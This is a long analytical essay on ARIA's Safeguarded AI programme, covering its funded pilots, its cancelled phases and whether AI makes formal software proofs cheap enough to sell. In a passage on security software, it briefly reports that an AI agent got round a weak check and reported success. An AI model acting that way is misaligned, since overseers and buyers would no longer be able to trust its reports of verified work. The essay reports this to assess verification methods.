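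The commercial question was therefore whether a lack of guarantees kept operators from using AI. The obstacle might instead have been the price, their regulator or 40-year-old equipment that no AI could control, and a certificate would solve none of these.

The machine-learning part of the programme dealt with the cost of supply. ARIA wanted to challenge the claim that, even if people could specify safety in the real world, training an AI to produce provably safe solutions would not be economically competitive. A market could develop only if people could specify safety and this claim was wrong.

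### Customers as paid participants

ARIA invited applications for the applied work on 7 August 2024. It offered £5.4m to about ten teams for pilot projects of 12 to 15 months. A second phase would give £8.4m (£8.2m elsewhere in the same call) to between two and four teams, each building a product for a different industry. ARIA's most ambitious goal was for an operator to be using one of these products in its operations by 2028, in a field where full use would be worth billions of pounds.

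During the pilots, the teams had to learn what customers needed, obtain data, record how well existing methods worked and find a credible route to deployment. They also had to write a series of increasingly difficult test problems. For the grid, the series might begin with two generators and end with hundreds of power stations and a million batteries. ARIA intended to use these problems as benchmarks for the whole programme, including the toolmakers' work.

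The teams wrote these models by hand or adapted existing ones, because the AI tools for writing them were not ready. The pilots could therefore show whether an industry was suitable for a gatekeeper, but not whether the full process worked.

Customers such as a hospital group or a grid company could also apply for funding to answer the developers' questions and supply information about their operations. Innovate UK Business Connect's notice to applicants, *ARIA*, said that ARIA would pay all of a project's costs where necessary and that matching funds were not essential. This made it easier for cautious companies to take part, but it meant that their participation did not show they valued the product. Digital Security by Design, the British programme that promoted CHERI processors, had at least expected industry to share the cost.

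Under another rule, ARIA wanted projects in industries where unreliability was already a serious barrier to using AI and where its methods could remove that barrier. This was a sensible way to choose projects, but it gave every team that wanted the money a reason to argue that its customers were waiting for guarantees. Statements to that effect in the teams' announcements are therefore weak evidence of demand.

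ARIA also looked for problems where the science was settled and the difficulty came from the number of components. It wanted each industry to have an existing method, even a costly or approximate one, to measure a new controller against. Its suggestions included railway signals, mobile networks, bioreactors, sewage works and school curricula.

ARIA left verified software off the list. It considered verified software "highly suitable" for a simplified gatekeeper, but thought the AI community already saw it as possible and valuable. ARIA's mission was to change what people thought possible, and it expected to do more of that with physical systems.

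### The nine projects

ARIA signed its first contract with HASH, a British software start-up, on 17 December 2024, according to ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2024). ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025), which covers January to March 2025, lists eight more awards for the track. The total is about £4.8m, less than the £5.4m on offer.

| Lead | Field | Award | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| HASH | Drug supply chains | £818,134 | 15 months |
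| University of Oxford | Business processes, and flexible use of power, in two projects | £769,154 and £499,999 | 15 months each |
| University of Birmingham | Not given | £623,522 | 15 months |
| Mind Foundry | Not given | £549,324 | 10 months |
| University of Exeter | Not given | £504,257 | 15 months |
| Net AI | Probably mobile networks, the company's main business | £501,900 | 15 months |
| University of York | Automated driving | £460,329 | 15 months |
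| Lindus Health | Probably clinical trials, which the company runs | £119,189 | 15 months |

ARIA's lists name the programme behind each award but not the project, so matching awards to the track took some inference. Birmingham won two Safeguarded AI grants that quarter, and the one in the table is the more likely match because its length fits the track. The lists also don't show which of Oxford's two awards belongs to which project. But the count of nine teams matches the figure in University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

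HASH, Oxford and York all mention work with industry in their announcements, but none names a company that agreed to try the results.

### What came out of them

HASH's project has the most publicly reported results. The project, SAILS, aimed to make drug supply chains cheaper and more reliable. ARIA reports that the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, built a library and mathematical models of their processes, and identified the most promising uses for guaranteed-safe AI. That is substantial market research for a 15-month project, but ARIA does not say in its summary what the interviewees asked for, which uses were most promising or whether anyone offered to pay.

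HASH also makes Petrinaut, an editor and simulator for Petri nets, which are mathematical models of processes in which many things happen at once. A Petri net has "places" where items wait and steps that move items between places. In a drug supply chain, a batch of vaccine might wait in a place called "made" until a testing step moves it to "approved" or "rejected", and the shipping step might accept only approved batches. A program can then check that no order of events sends an untested batch to a hospital, however many batches are moving at once. According to HASH, this work feeds into the programme's toolkit, so it will be useful to ARIA even if no drug company buys anything.

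At Oxford, Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker set out to check AI systems that analyse and automate business processes. They planned to use PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities in systems that behave partly at random. Suppose an AI system handles a hospital referral in two steps and has a 1% chance of an error at each. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, so the system would just meet a limit of 2%. PRISM can do this calculation for processes with too many branches to work through by hand. The project aimed to produce a workflow for this kind of analysis and a set of safety benchmarks.

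Oxford's other project, SAGEflex, resembled the car-battery example. Thomas Morstyn and Jakob Foerster wanted millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries to adjust their power use to suit the grid. Central control of so many devices would be too complex, so the team looked at multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each device learns by trial and error to make its own decisions in cooperation with the others. Without safeguards, thousands of cars might learn to start charging at the same time, when electricity is cheap, and overload a substation. The project was to produce safety specifications, a set of test problems and a software platform for comparing solutions.

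In its description of the project, Oxford's engineering department cites an International Energy Agency estimate that smart flexibility could cut the cost of reinforcing the world's electricity networks by $270bn by 2040 (University of Oxford). But that estimate covers flexible demand however operators achieve it, and simple timers and cheaper night rates already provide some of it. A guarantee would add only the savings that nobody could safely get without one.

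The York team's project, SAFER-ADS, received £460,000 to study how the most advanced AI models could safely form part of a complete automated driving system (University of York, *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding*, 2025). All of the driving was in simulation. The researchers wanted to find out what happens to a safety argument when the AI moves from one narrow task, such as recognising a pedestrian, to much broader ones. They planned to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, that would fit existing car safety standards and regulations.

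York's approach makes commercial sense because carmakers already have to meet those standards and would not need persuading that a safety case is worth having. Simon Burton, who led the project, argued that traditional software assurance is not enough for complex AI in ambiguous situations. The project did not need a buyer, but if regulators come to agree with him, carmakers will have to buy better assurance.

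ARIA's programme page describes no results from the other eight projects, partly because of the funding terms. Teams owned the models and control systems they developed, and could mark customers' information as confidential to the programme. These terms make a drug company more likely to discuss its weaknesses, but they also mean that ARIA may know much more about demand than it has published.

### What users would pay for

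Neither ARIA nor HASH has published a price, an order or a letter of intent from the track. Oxford came closest to a statement of demand when it explained SAGEflex by saying that the lack of safety guarantees has prevented grid operators and other companies from adopting this type of AI. Morstyn called this lack "the fundamental gap for industry adoption". His expert opinion may well be right, but it comes from the supplier, and ARIA's selection rules favoured that argument.

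Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, is already working with Tapestry, a project at Alphabet's innovation lab, on a "Grand Optimiser" to help its control room decide which power stations, wind farms and batteries to call on. NESO expects its wider AI programme to improve reliability and reduce the cost of balancing the grid. The Grand Optimiser's task is different from coordinating millions of household devices, and probably easier to supervise, because the control room sends instructions to far fewer sites. But NESO started this work before ARIA's certificates existed, and a supplier of certified controllers would have to offer it something it could not already get from Tapestry.

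Existing methods may be good enough in some industries. The pilots were supposed to record how well each industry already managed, and the product phase would have compared a new controller with that baseline. A supply chain manager who loses 1% of shipments and can insure them cheaply has little use for a proof, but one who loses 10% of a drug that patients cannot replace might pay a lot for it. No comparison with existing methods has been published for any of the nine projects, so it is impossible to say which industries need something better.

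HASH said in May 2026 that it had been working with firms in chemicals and drug manufacturing to develop, test and deploy its methods, and it invited others "interested in testing out" the technology to get in touch. This suggests that the market was at an early stage, because a supplier with several paying customers would normally mention them in such an invitation.

### How the plan came apart

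The change took place in two stages:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | ARIA invites applications to the cyber-physical track |
| December 2024 to February 2025 | ARIA signs the nine awards |
| April 2025 | ARIA opens the competition for an £18m machine-learning award |
| Autumn 2025 | ARIA stops the competition |
| 28 November 2025 | ARIA explains the decision in public |
| Between January and May 2026 | ARIA drops the second phase of the cyber-physical track |
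| May 2026 | ARIA publishes its revised thesis and the cybersecurity call |
| July 2026 | Planned date for choosing two to four industries |
| End of 2027 | Planned date for finished products or real pilots |

ARIA planned to give the £18m, almost a third of the programme's budget, to a single non-profit organisation. The organisation would adapt the best existing AI models to write world models, design controllers and produce certificates. ARIA set aside £1m for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals, and warned them that it might choose none of them.

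Full proposals were due on 1 October 2025 (ARIA). David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, recalled in an interview with ARIA that shortly before the deadline he told two colleagues he would probably not select a winner. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, suggested stopping the competition immediately. ARIA's chief executive, Ilan Gur, agreed in a call soon afterwards. Kathleen Fisher had not yet succeeded Gur, so the decision was not an attempt by her to steer the agency back towards the kind of work she had managed at DARPA.

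The applied phase lasted a few months longer. In an undated notice that dates the first decision to "late last year", ARIA said it would not go ahead with the second call for cyber-physical applications, but that existing projects would run to their planned end.

ARIA made the first decision while most of the pilots were still under way. If work began when the awards were signed, Mind Foundry's project ended in November 2025 and the other eight ended between March and May 2026. On that timing, the second decision came before some teams had finished, and before July, when ARIA had planned to choose between them. ARIA met every team each quarter, so it had some knowledge of their progress when it made the decisions.

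### ARIA's reasons

Dalrymple said he dropped the £18m machine-learning award because AI companies would soon provide most of what it was meant to pay for, so the money would add little. Each of the last four or five leading models had exceeded his expectations, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, showed the same trend.

That reason does not explain why the applied phase ended. If general-purpose AI was getting better at writing models and proofs, the teams working on grids and supply chains would have had better tools at no cost to ARIA, and their products should have become easier to build.

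ARIA's stated reason for cutting the applied phase short had more to do with public policy than with products. AI companies usually sell general access to a model, which customers can ask for almost anything. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a much safer alternative, in which customers would receive only solutions that had passed through a gatekeeper. This depended on developers keeping the most dangerous models out of general circulation. ARIA said that AI had advanced faster than it projected and that it could no longer assume developers would do this.

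ARIA had originally hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI needs gatekeepers, and a few successful products might have persuaded governments and large buyers to insist on them. But a certified controller at one grid company does not stop a criminal from misusing the same model elsewhere if anyone can use that model directly. The main safety argument for the demonstrations therefore depended on the consensus, and it weakened as hope of reaching one faded.

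The commercial argument does not depend on that consensus. An operator that could save £14m a year with a certified controller would save it even if every other company in the country used AI without safeguards. ARIA's plans for the machine-learning work had focused on harm the controller itself might cause, and a grid operator has as much reason to worry about that as before.

ARIA also argued that cybersecurity was the more urgent use for its tools. Dalrymple added that results come faster in information technology, which mattered because he now expected AI to change society sooner. A team can attack and repair software within weeks, whereas a grid company might want to watch a new controller through a winter before relying on it. A programme that ends in 2027 therefore has a practical reason to prefer software. This suggests that customers for physical systems would have been slow, though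 not necessarily unwilling.

ARIA's new direction is in a field it excluded in 2024 because people already believed in it. That may make customers easier to find, but by ARIA's earlier reasoning there are fewer people left to persuade.

None of the stated reasons for the cancellation was a lack of demand for guaranteed-safe AI, and ARIA stopped before testing the market. But its silence on demand gives little reason to think customers were waiting. If two or three operators had offered to pay half the cost of a product, ARIA would have had a strong reason to continue at least those projects, and would probably have said so.

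### The evidence that was lost

The second phase would have put two to four products in front of real operators, who could have compared each one with their present method and decided whether the savings justified the effort of maintaining a world model. Their lawyers and regulators would have had to decide whether to accept a certificate as evidence. A sale would depend on both decisions, and interviews are a poor way to predict them because people find it easy to praise a product they do not yet have to pay for.

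Even so, the full programme might not have shown much about demand by the end of 2027. Under the April 2025 schedule, the toolmakers would have finished their software in August or September 2027, leaving the applied teams about four months with the complete version before their products were due. ARIA would also have paid for the development, so at best an operator would have been running a subsidised pilot, and the first renewal at full price would have come after the programme closed.

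The loss was greatest for industries where no private company is doing similar work. NESO will learn something about AI in the control room from its project with Tapestry, whatever ARIA does, but nobody has announced a comparable trial of certified controllers for drug supply chains. ARIA could still recover part of the evidence cheaply by asking HASH to publish an anonymous summary of its 80 interviews, covering the problems people described and how much they already spend on them.

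ARIA said it was considering extensions for a small number of teams that had made exceptional progress, but did not name them. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026), which covers January to March, lists changes that increased a contract's value by more than half, and none of them was for any of the nine teams. Smaller extensions would not appear there, and ARIA may have agreed others later.

HASH is the most likely candidate. Its original contract was due to end in March 2026, but in May it still described its pilots with chemical and drug companies as current work. It could also be paying for them itself or from other income. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) for July to September shows that HASH had won a second Safeguarded AI contract, worth £3.04m over 30 months, apparently to lead the work on how people and AI systems write and check models together.

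The second contract, which pays HASH to build tools for ARIA's programme, is nearly four times as large as the one for drug supply chains. HASH may use those tools to win industrial customers, and it says it is still investing in world models, although ARIA has stepped back from part of that research. For now, ARIA, which hoped to find a market for guaranteed-safe AI, is HASH's largest known source of income from it.

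## Whether AI makes proof cheap enough to sell

ARIA moved its applied work to cybersecurity partly because it expected AI to make software proofs much cheaper. If the third view of demand is right, a large enough fall in price should bring in companies that have so far refused to pay. Of the earlier hypothetical 100 companies, 90 would pay no more than £20,000 for a proof. AI has sharply reduced the human work needed to find proofs, but people still have to decide what to prove and check that the specification captures it. There is little public sign yet of new paying customers.

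### What seL4's proof cost

Published figures for the effort behind seL4 range from 13 to 27 person-years because they cover different work. The proof took 11 person-years, and designing and writing the kernel took another two, which makes 13. The figure of 20 includes the proof and the nine person-years the team spent on proof tools, but not design and coding. Ammann's call for cybersecurity proposals gives 27 without a breakdown. Design, coding, tools and proof total only 22, so 27 may include later proofs, such as those about keeping programs isolated.

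Estimates of the kernel's size vary a little too. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, gives 8,700 lines of C for the version in the original proof, while Ammann gives 9,300. If a specialist costs £100,000 a year, including overheads, the figures work out as follows:

| What the figure counts | Person-years | Cost | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof only | 11 | £1.1m | £126 |
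| Proof and kernel | 13 | £1.3m | £149 |
| Proof and reusable tools | 20 | £2.0m | £230 |
| Total in ARIA's call | 27 | £2.7m | £290 |

A team that had to build its own tools would therefore pay about £230 a line. To verify the whole kernel for £20,000, it would have to cut that to £2.30.

The cost was high because the proof was far longer than the program. The seL4 team wrote about 165,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, or about 19 lines of proof per line of code. Donaldson cites a study of seL4 and other large proofs, which suggests that a proof's length grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. Doubling the statement's length would then quadruple the proof's length, so a much larger system could cost well over £230 a line of code.

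Updating the proof when the code changes costs extra. After the seL4 team added one feature, called reply capabilities, updating the proof took about a person-year, or £100,000 at the same rate. That may be tolerable for a kernel, which changes slowly, but a company that releases a new version of its app every fortnight could not spend that much time on each update.

### Proofs that AI can write

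AI suits this work because a proof checker rejects its wrong attempts, which cost only computing time.

A large test of this ability dates from September 2025. *A benchmark for vericoding*, by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, contains 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, an AI model has to write both a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. Given the two clauses for the throttle routine, for instance, it would have to produce the three lines of code and the proof with three cases. The researchers used off-the-shelf models and three programming languages with proof tools:

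| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Rust, with the Verus tool | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

Dafny passes most of the detailed reasoning to an automatic solver, whereas Lean usually needs more steps spelled out. The three sets also contain different problems, so the gap does not measure the languages alone. Bursuc and colleagues report that success rose from 68% to 96% in about a year on an easier task, in which the model is given a Dafny program and supplies only the proof.

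These scores are already old. Donaldson, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, thinks the best models of late 2025 were much better at formal proof than earlier ones. Donaldson had never used Lean but made rapid progress on a sizeable proof about randomly generated data with one of those models, Claude Opus 4.5. A shortage of specialists matters less if a newcomer to a proof tool can do this, although Donaldson had worked on formal methods for 12 years and so was not a typical newcomer.

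By mid-2026, AI could work through thousands of proofs without help. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a system called Aria, which has no connection with the British agency. Its developers ran it on four core modules of Iris, a library for reasoning about programs that do several things at once. The modules contain 4,257 lemmas, the smaller theorems from which larger ones are built. Aria handles them in a loop:

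1. One program lists the lemmas that still need a proof.
2. An AI agent writes a proof for a lemma and submits it to the checker.
3. If the checker rejects the proof, a second agent receives the error message and the part still to prove, and revises the attempt.
4. The loop continues until the checker accepts the proof or the agents reach a limit on attempts.

Aria proved all 4,257 in about 380 hours of model time, or a little over five minutes each. Nobody intervened after starting it.

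This is strong evidence that writing proofs has become cheap, but that is only part of the work on a new project. People had already worked out which lemmas Iris needed and how to state them. Iris is also a public library with human-written proofs, some of which the models may have seen in training. On a new project, as Donaldson explains, a small lemma can turn out to be unprovable without an extra condition, which then has to be added to every theorem that depends on the lemma.

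Anthropic applied the same idea to ordinary software in a project with the start-up Theorem. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic's model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs.

The properties proved can be narrow. For one library for RISC-V chips, the proof covers test programs that do one thing at a time. It shows that they cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but does not cover larger inputs or whether the library computes the right answer. Anthropic compares this work with seL4's 20 person-years, but the seL4 effort proved everything the kernel's code should do. Together, the two projects show that AI has made some useful guarantees quick to obtain, but not how much it has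 cut the price of a proof like seL4's.

### A new price, as far as anyone can calculate it

*Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) comes closer to giving a price because it estimates how long people spent checking the results. Its AI-assisted system, ACCORD, proved memory safety for 259 functions in seven pieces of C code, including industrial cryptographic modules. It also proved that two of the seven met their specifications. One was a structure for keeping data sorted, and the other was ML-DSA, a digital signature method designed to resist attack by quantum computers.

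Human review took an estimated 10 minutes to eight hours per case. If a reviewer costs £100,000 a year, an hour costs roughly £60, so each case cost between £10 and £480 to review. If all seven cases had taken eight hours, the total would be about £3,400, or £13 per function, which almost any software company could afford.

The bill leaves out computing time and the work of building ACCORD. Most of the proofs establish only memory safety, and they depend on contracts. Suppose the contract for a function that copies song titles requires the caller to provide at least 100 bytes of space. The function may be safe under that contract, but the title can still overflow if the rest of the program provides only 50 bytes. ACCORD addresses this by modelling how the functions are meant to work together and writing contracts that fit the model. A buyer's engineers would still have to confirm that their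 program uses the functions in the same way.

In a hypothetical £300,000 contract for a fuller proof, £240,000 might pay for finding the proof and £60,000 for the specification, assumptions and review. If AI made finding the proof free, the price would fall by four-fifths, to £60,000. That would still be three times what the 90 reluctant companies were willing to pay, so a supplier would also need to cut the cost of the specification to sell to them.

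### What people still have to check

Writing specifications is hard to automate because a proof checker cannot check whether a specification matches what the customer wanted. As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which are "exactly the artifacts humans need to understand and audit carefully".

SoTA Letters reports that general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. That guarantee is valuable to anyone who stores files, but a program that returned every file unchanged would also meet the specification, much as a throttle stuck at 0 met an incomplete one.

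Mistakes in security software are harder to spot. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote and verified a collection of security programs in the SPARK language, but some defects survived. One encoder for post-quantum cryptography was correct for only one of the parameter sets it might be used with. A key derivation, the step that turns one secret into several keys, had items in the wrong order but passed every check. If a specification required only two keys of the right length, for example, code that swapped the keys would still meet it, but the device would be unable to communicate with anyone else's device.

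In the same project, an agent also got round a weak check and reported success. Human engineers take shortcuts too, but an AI system makes so many attempts that it is more likely to find any gap in the checks. This gives buyers a reason to pay for a stronger proof checker, and ARIA has made proof-checking software one of its targets for verification.

Anthony Hall, a software engineer, argued in *Seven Myths of Formal Methods* (1990) that specifications need only straightforward mathematics that any practising engineer should know, but Donaldson has found them harder than that. Both could be right about different products. The same rule against writing outside a program's memory works for thousands of programs, whereas each kind of insulin pump needs its own definition of a safe dose. AI should therefore reduce the price of guarantees that many programs share much faster than the price of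 guarantees specific to one product.

AI can also help write specifications. *SWE-Proof* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models can resolve real problems in existing software with machine-checked proofs. Models generated its specifications, reference solutions and proofs, and other models audited and judged the work before the researchers reviewed it. The method also translates code into languages that the proof tools can handle. A proof about the translation is useful to the original program's owner only if the two behave alike, so someone must also check that they do.

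A supplier also has to convince people who did not watch the work. Ammann notes that a regulator or another company needs good reason to believe that a proof concerns the system it has received rather than another version. A valid proof about last month's code is of little use to a customer whose program has since changed. Tools could automatically check that the proof and program match, but both sides must first agree on what to compare.

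### Testing is becoming cheaper too

Buyers compare the price of proof with the price of testing, which the price hypothesis usually leaves out. Donaldson spent years trying to make formal methods work on large programs, then turned in about 2014 to fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs to see what breaks. Fuzzing gives no guarantee, but it worked on projects with millions of lines of code and found bugs that developers quickly fixed. Google bought the company that Donaldson founded to test graphics software this way, so Donaldson had a customer for fuzzing before having one for formal methods.

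AI has also made bug-finding more powerful. According to Ammann's call, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated 14 of them high severity. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use the flaw to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to that machine.

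Ammann treats this as a reason to move to proofs, because attackers can use the same models, but software makers can use them too. Suppose a company expects to lose £100,000 a year to attacks on one component, and a £5,000 AI bug hunt would prevent 90% of the losses. Even a perfect proof would then save only another £10,000 a year. If attackers use AI to find the remaining bugs and raise those losses to £30,000 a year, a £20,000 proof would pay for itself within a year. Cheap AI can therefore create demand for proofs or replace them, depending on how many serious bugs testing misses.

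The OpenBSD flaw strengthens the case for proof, since careful people had missed it for decades. The 22 Firefox bugs could support testing, because it can find that many, or proof, because there were that many to find.

### ARIA's cybersecurity call as an experiment

ARIA is testing whether AI has lowered the cost of proof. In May 2026 it offered £20m for teams to build security software fit for real use, with machine-checked proofs of its key properties. AI has to be central to the work. Each building team receives about £2.5m to £3.5m, and a separate red team receives £2m to £3m to attack their software.

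Work proceeds in eight-week cycles:

1. For six weeks, a team builds and verifies a component against a stated specification and threat model.
2. For one week, the red team tries to break it and records what it tried, with enough detail for others to repeat any successful attack.
3. In the last week, the team studies the report and chooses its next target with ARIA.

The short cycles are meant to keep the targets difficult as AI improves. A team might start with a small component that is useful by itself and then extend it. ARIA suggests, for example, SSH, the standard way to log in to a server remotely. A team could first verify the code that reads incoming messages and authenticates users, then add the code that handles several tasks over one connection, and finally produce a complete server to replace the existing one. The first step alone would be valuable, because in 2024 researchers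 disclosed a bug in the most common SSH server that could let an attacker take over a machine without a password.

Another suggestion is a verified "control plane" for WireGuard, software that encrypts connections between computers. A company using WireGuard needs a control plane to tell each device which others it may reach. ARIA wants a proof that each device can learn about and reach only what the company's policy allows, even after an administrator revokes a stolen laptop's access. The proof would assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that the company has identified its devices and users correctly, so it would not rule out a thief getting in by persuading the help desk to register a new laptop. Tailscale and Cloudflare already have widely used control planes without such proofs, so customers could compare the verified version with those.

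seL4's cost was almost entirely skilled labour, but under ARIA's budget computing could be the larger cost. ARIA expects a team of two to four people to spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average eight-week cycle. Three people at £100,000 a year would cost about £46,000 over the same period, so computing could cost about four times as much as the people. If computing prices keep falling, the price of a proof could fall with them.

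ARIA's spending also allows a rough test of the hypothesis. A project that runs from September 2026 to November 2027 has time for about seven cycles. A budget of £3m allows about £430,000 a cycle, enough to verify roughly 1,900 lines at seL4's cost of £230 a line. A team that verified 20,000 lines to the same depth in one cycle would have cut the cost more than tenfold. It would need to verify about 190,000 lines to achieve the hundredfold cut that would make seL4 affordable for a customer with £20,000 to spend.

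This comparison is possible only if ARIA publishes what each team verified and how much the team spent. The depth of each proof matters as much as the number of lines, because proving memory safety for 190,000 lines could be easier than fully verifying 2,000. ARIA also has no comparison group working without AI, so the only baselines are older projects on different software.

The experiment measures the cost of producing a new proof better than the cost of maintaining one. Every eight weeks, teams choose a new target or an extension, and ARIA says it will consider whether the results are maintainable. ARIA could learn more about maintenance by giving a team an unexpected change to software it had already verified and recording how much work the new proof took. That figure could be compared directly with the person-year seL4 required for one new feature.

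One week is also much shorter than the six weeks the HACMS attackers had. ARIA's red team can watch the software being built and use AI to prepare, which should partly make up for the shorter time. But under Ammann's call, the red team was expected to deal with three to five teams at once, and ARIA has since funded more projects than that. Unless ARIA has hired more attackers or staggered the cycles, each system may get less attention than planned.

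ARIA treats adoption as the final test, and its intellectual property terms reflect this. Teams own the software but must publish all specifications and proofs so that others can inspect them. If a team takes no steps towards sale or use within 12 months of finishing, ARIA may give the commercial rights to someone else or require the team to release the software openly. A team that is close to deployment may receive more money.

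### The eight projects

Ammann's programme now funds eight projects, rather than the three to six teams originally planned. ARIA has committed £22m, an average of £2.75m per project. It says their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

Keystone, a collaboration between Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, appears to be one of the eight. Donaldson, who works on it, says ARIA funds it to build verified software with AI and proof assistants, particularly the systems that serve large language models to users. That focus matches one of the priorities in the call. These systems often handle requests from many customers on the same machines. A proof could show that one company's confidential prompt can never appear in another's answer, or that an outsider cannot copy the model.

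If the timetable held, the first cycle ended in late October 2026 and the second will end just before Christmas. ARIA has reported no results on its programme page. Even good early results would mostly concern the technology, because a hospital or power company is unlikely to install a component that a team has worked on for only eight weeks.

The call also remains open. Ammann first planned to review applications about once a month, but now reviews them in quarterly batches. Innovate UK Business Connect listed 31 October as the deadline for the latest batch and 30 November as the date applicants would be told the outcome. ARIA expects to fund only a few more projects this way, and may fund none.

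### Who is paying now

Large technology companies are the clearest private users of proofs, and many do the work themselves. AWS has used Dafny heavily and helped to develop it. AWS engineers have verified an authorisation engine, the software that decides whether to allow a request. They have continued despite a problem that Donaldson describes. Dafny's automatic solver can be so sensitive that a small edit elsewhere in a program makes a finished proof fail. The problem got worse as the authorisation engine's code grew, and at times it delayed releases.

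AWS has kept paying skilled staff to deal with these failures when it could have gone back to testing alone, which is good evidence of demand. AI might lower its costs by repairing the failed proofs. But AWS does this work in-house, which brings no income to a company that sells proofs. AWS was also already a user before the recent models arrived, so its example cannot show that lower prices attract new customers.

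Anthropic's project on 123 open-source libraries is a different kind of private spending, because the libraries' users get some protection without buying anything. The project also demonstrates what Anthropic's own model can do, so the company has a reason to pay for it even if no users would. A bank or phone maker paying Theorem to do the same for its private code would be better evidence of a market.

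Investors have put much larger sums into start-ups that combine AI with formal proof. Harmonic raised $100m in July 2025 and another $120m that November, and Axiom Math raised $64m in the autumn of 2025. Both began with mathematics, where a correct proof is the product and nobody has to write a specification for a device such as a drone or an insulin pump. Their investors are betting that the same skill will later be valuable in software and elsewhere. The three rounds total more than two and a half times what DARPA spent on HACMS, so private investors are plainly willing to pay for better proof technology, but their funding does not yet show that ordinary software companies will buy the results.

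If the price hypothesis is right, such companies should start to buy within a few years of a sharp fall in cost. Donaldson's step change came only about a year ago, so the lack of a visible rush to buy does not refute the hypothesis. A rise in purchases of automatic memory-safety proofs would support it for cheap, standard guarantees. It would hold for specialised products only if customers also paid for the specification.

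Little of the current private activity traces directly to HACMS or Safeguarded AI. AI companies had their own reasons to improve their models, and ARIA cancelled its £18m machine-learning award because it expected them to do so. Dafny and Lean both came from Microsoft's research laboratory. Other important tools came from publicly funded research. Researchers at Inria, France's national computing institute, created Rocq, the proof assistant that ACCORD uses, long before HACMS began. AI models have probably also learned from the publicly available proofs of seL4 and CompCert, although it is hard to say how much those proofs helped.

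Keystone is more likely to show a direct effect of public money. AI's progress drew Donaldson back to large-scale formal methods, and ARIA is paying for the work. The obvious customers are the cloud and AI companies that run large language models, which could buy the finished software or pay the team to adapt it. But ARIA requires the team to publish its specifications and proofs, and these companies have their own engineers and powerful models. They might use the specifications to build and verify their own versions. ARIA would then have helped spread the technology without creating a customer for the team it funded.

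## Whether success with software carries over to AI in the physical world

ARIA wants its security projects to lead to AI that helps run energy networks, transport and medical devices. In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann plans to move from cybersecurity to embedded systems first, and then to these uses. ARIA has not yet decided whether to open another call for applications in 2027. Security software would help the teams enter this larger market only if what they learn from it is useful there.

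The hope that verified software will lead to AI that is both guaranteed and competitive rests on five premises:

1. Verified software can resist skilled attackers.
2. A proof can be as dependable about a physical system, such as a power grid or a patient, as it is about code.
3. Engineers can still produce such a proof when part of the system has learned its behaviour from data.
4. For some jobs, customers will pay more for AI with a guarantee than for AI without one.
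5. Products for those jobs will together match general-purpose AI models in ability and price.

HACMS supports the premise about attackers, within its threat model. The premise about paying customers is largely untested, because ARIA cancelled the phase of its cyber-physical track that would have tested it. There is more evidence about the other three premises.

### A correct proof about the wrong world

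seL4's specification describes what its code must do, and the proof covers every input, so it makes no difference how often each input occurs. A guarantee about a patient usually limits how often something goes wrong, and that depends on how often each situation arises.

Suppose an AI system sets insulin doses. Its chance of giving a dangerous dose is 1 in 100,000 on an ordinary day and 1 in 1,000 on a day when the patient has a fever, which changes the body's response to insulin. The specification allows at most 3 dangerous doses per 100,000 patient-days. According to the world model, which engineers fitted to last year's records, patients have a fever on 1% of days. Then a flu outbreak raises the actual share to 10%.

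| Days with fever | Dangerous doses on ordinary days | Dangerous doses on fever days | Total per 100,000 patient-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as in the world model | 0.99 | 1 | 1.99 |
| 10%, in the outbreak | 0.9 | 10 | 10.9 |

The system stayed within its limit in the model but exceeds it more than threefold in the outbreak, even though the proof contains no mistake.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, tell engineers to assume that such shifts will happen, partly because powerful AI will itself create new situations. They propose including the uncertainty in the model. The engineers could let the share of fever days be anything up to 10%. The worst case would then be 10.9, and the checker would reject the system before any patient used it. A more cautious system that recognised fever and left those days to a nurse would pass, and its guarantee could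 hold during an outbreak, but the hospital would have to accept a less capable product and pay the nurse.

Guarantees also weaken over time. Dalrymple and colleagues reason that if the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers n steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is an hour and ε is 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is 99.8% for a day but only about 42% for a year. The value of ε is an estimate that no checker can confirm.

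Engineers could get around this by proving less. In Ammann's *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*, an advanced controller only has to keep the system in states from which a simpler backup could recover it, and engineers need to verify this just a couple of steps ahead. That could suit a drone, which can usually slow down or land, but it suits insulin dosing less well because a dose can't be removed once it is given.

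### The guaranteed-safe AI framework

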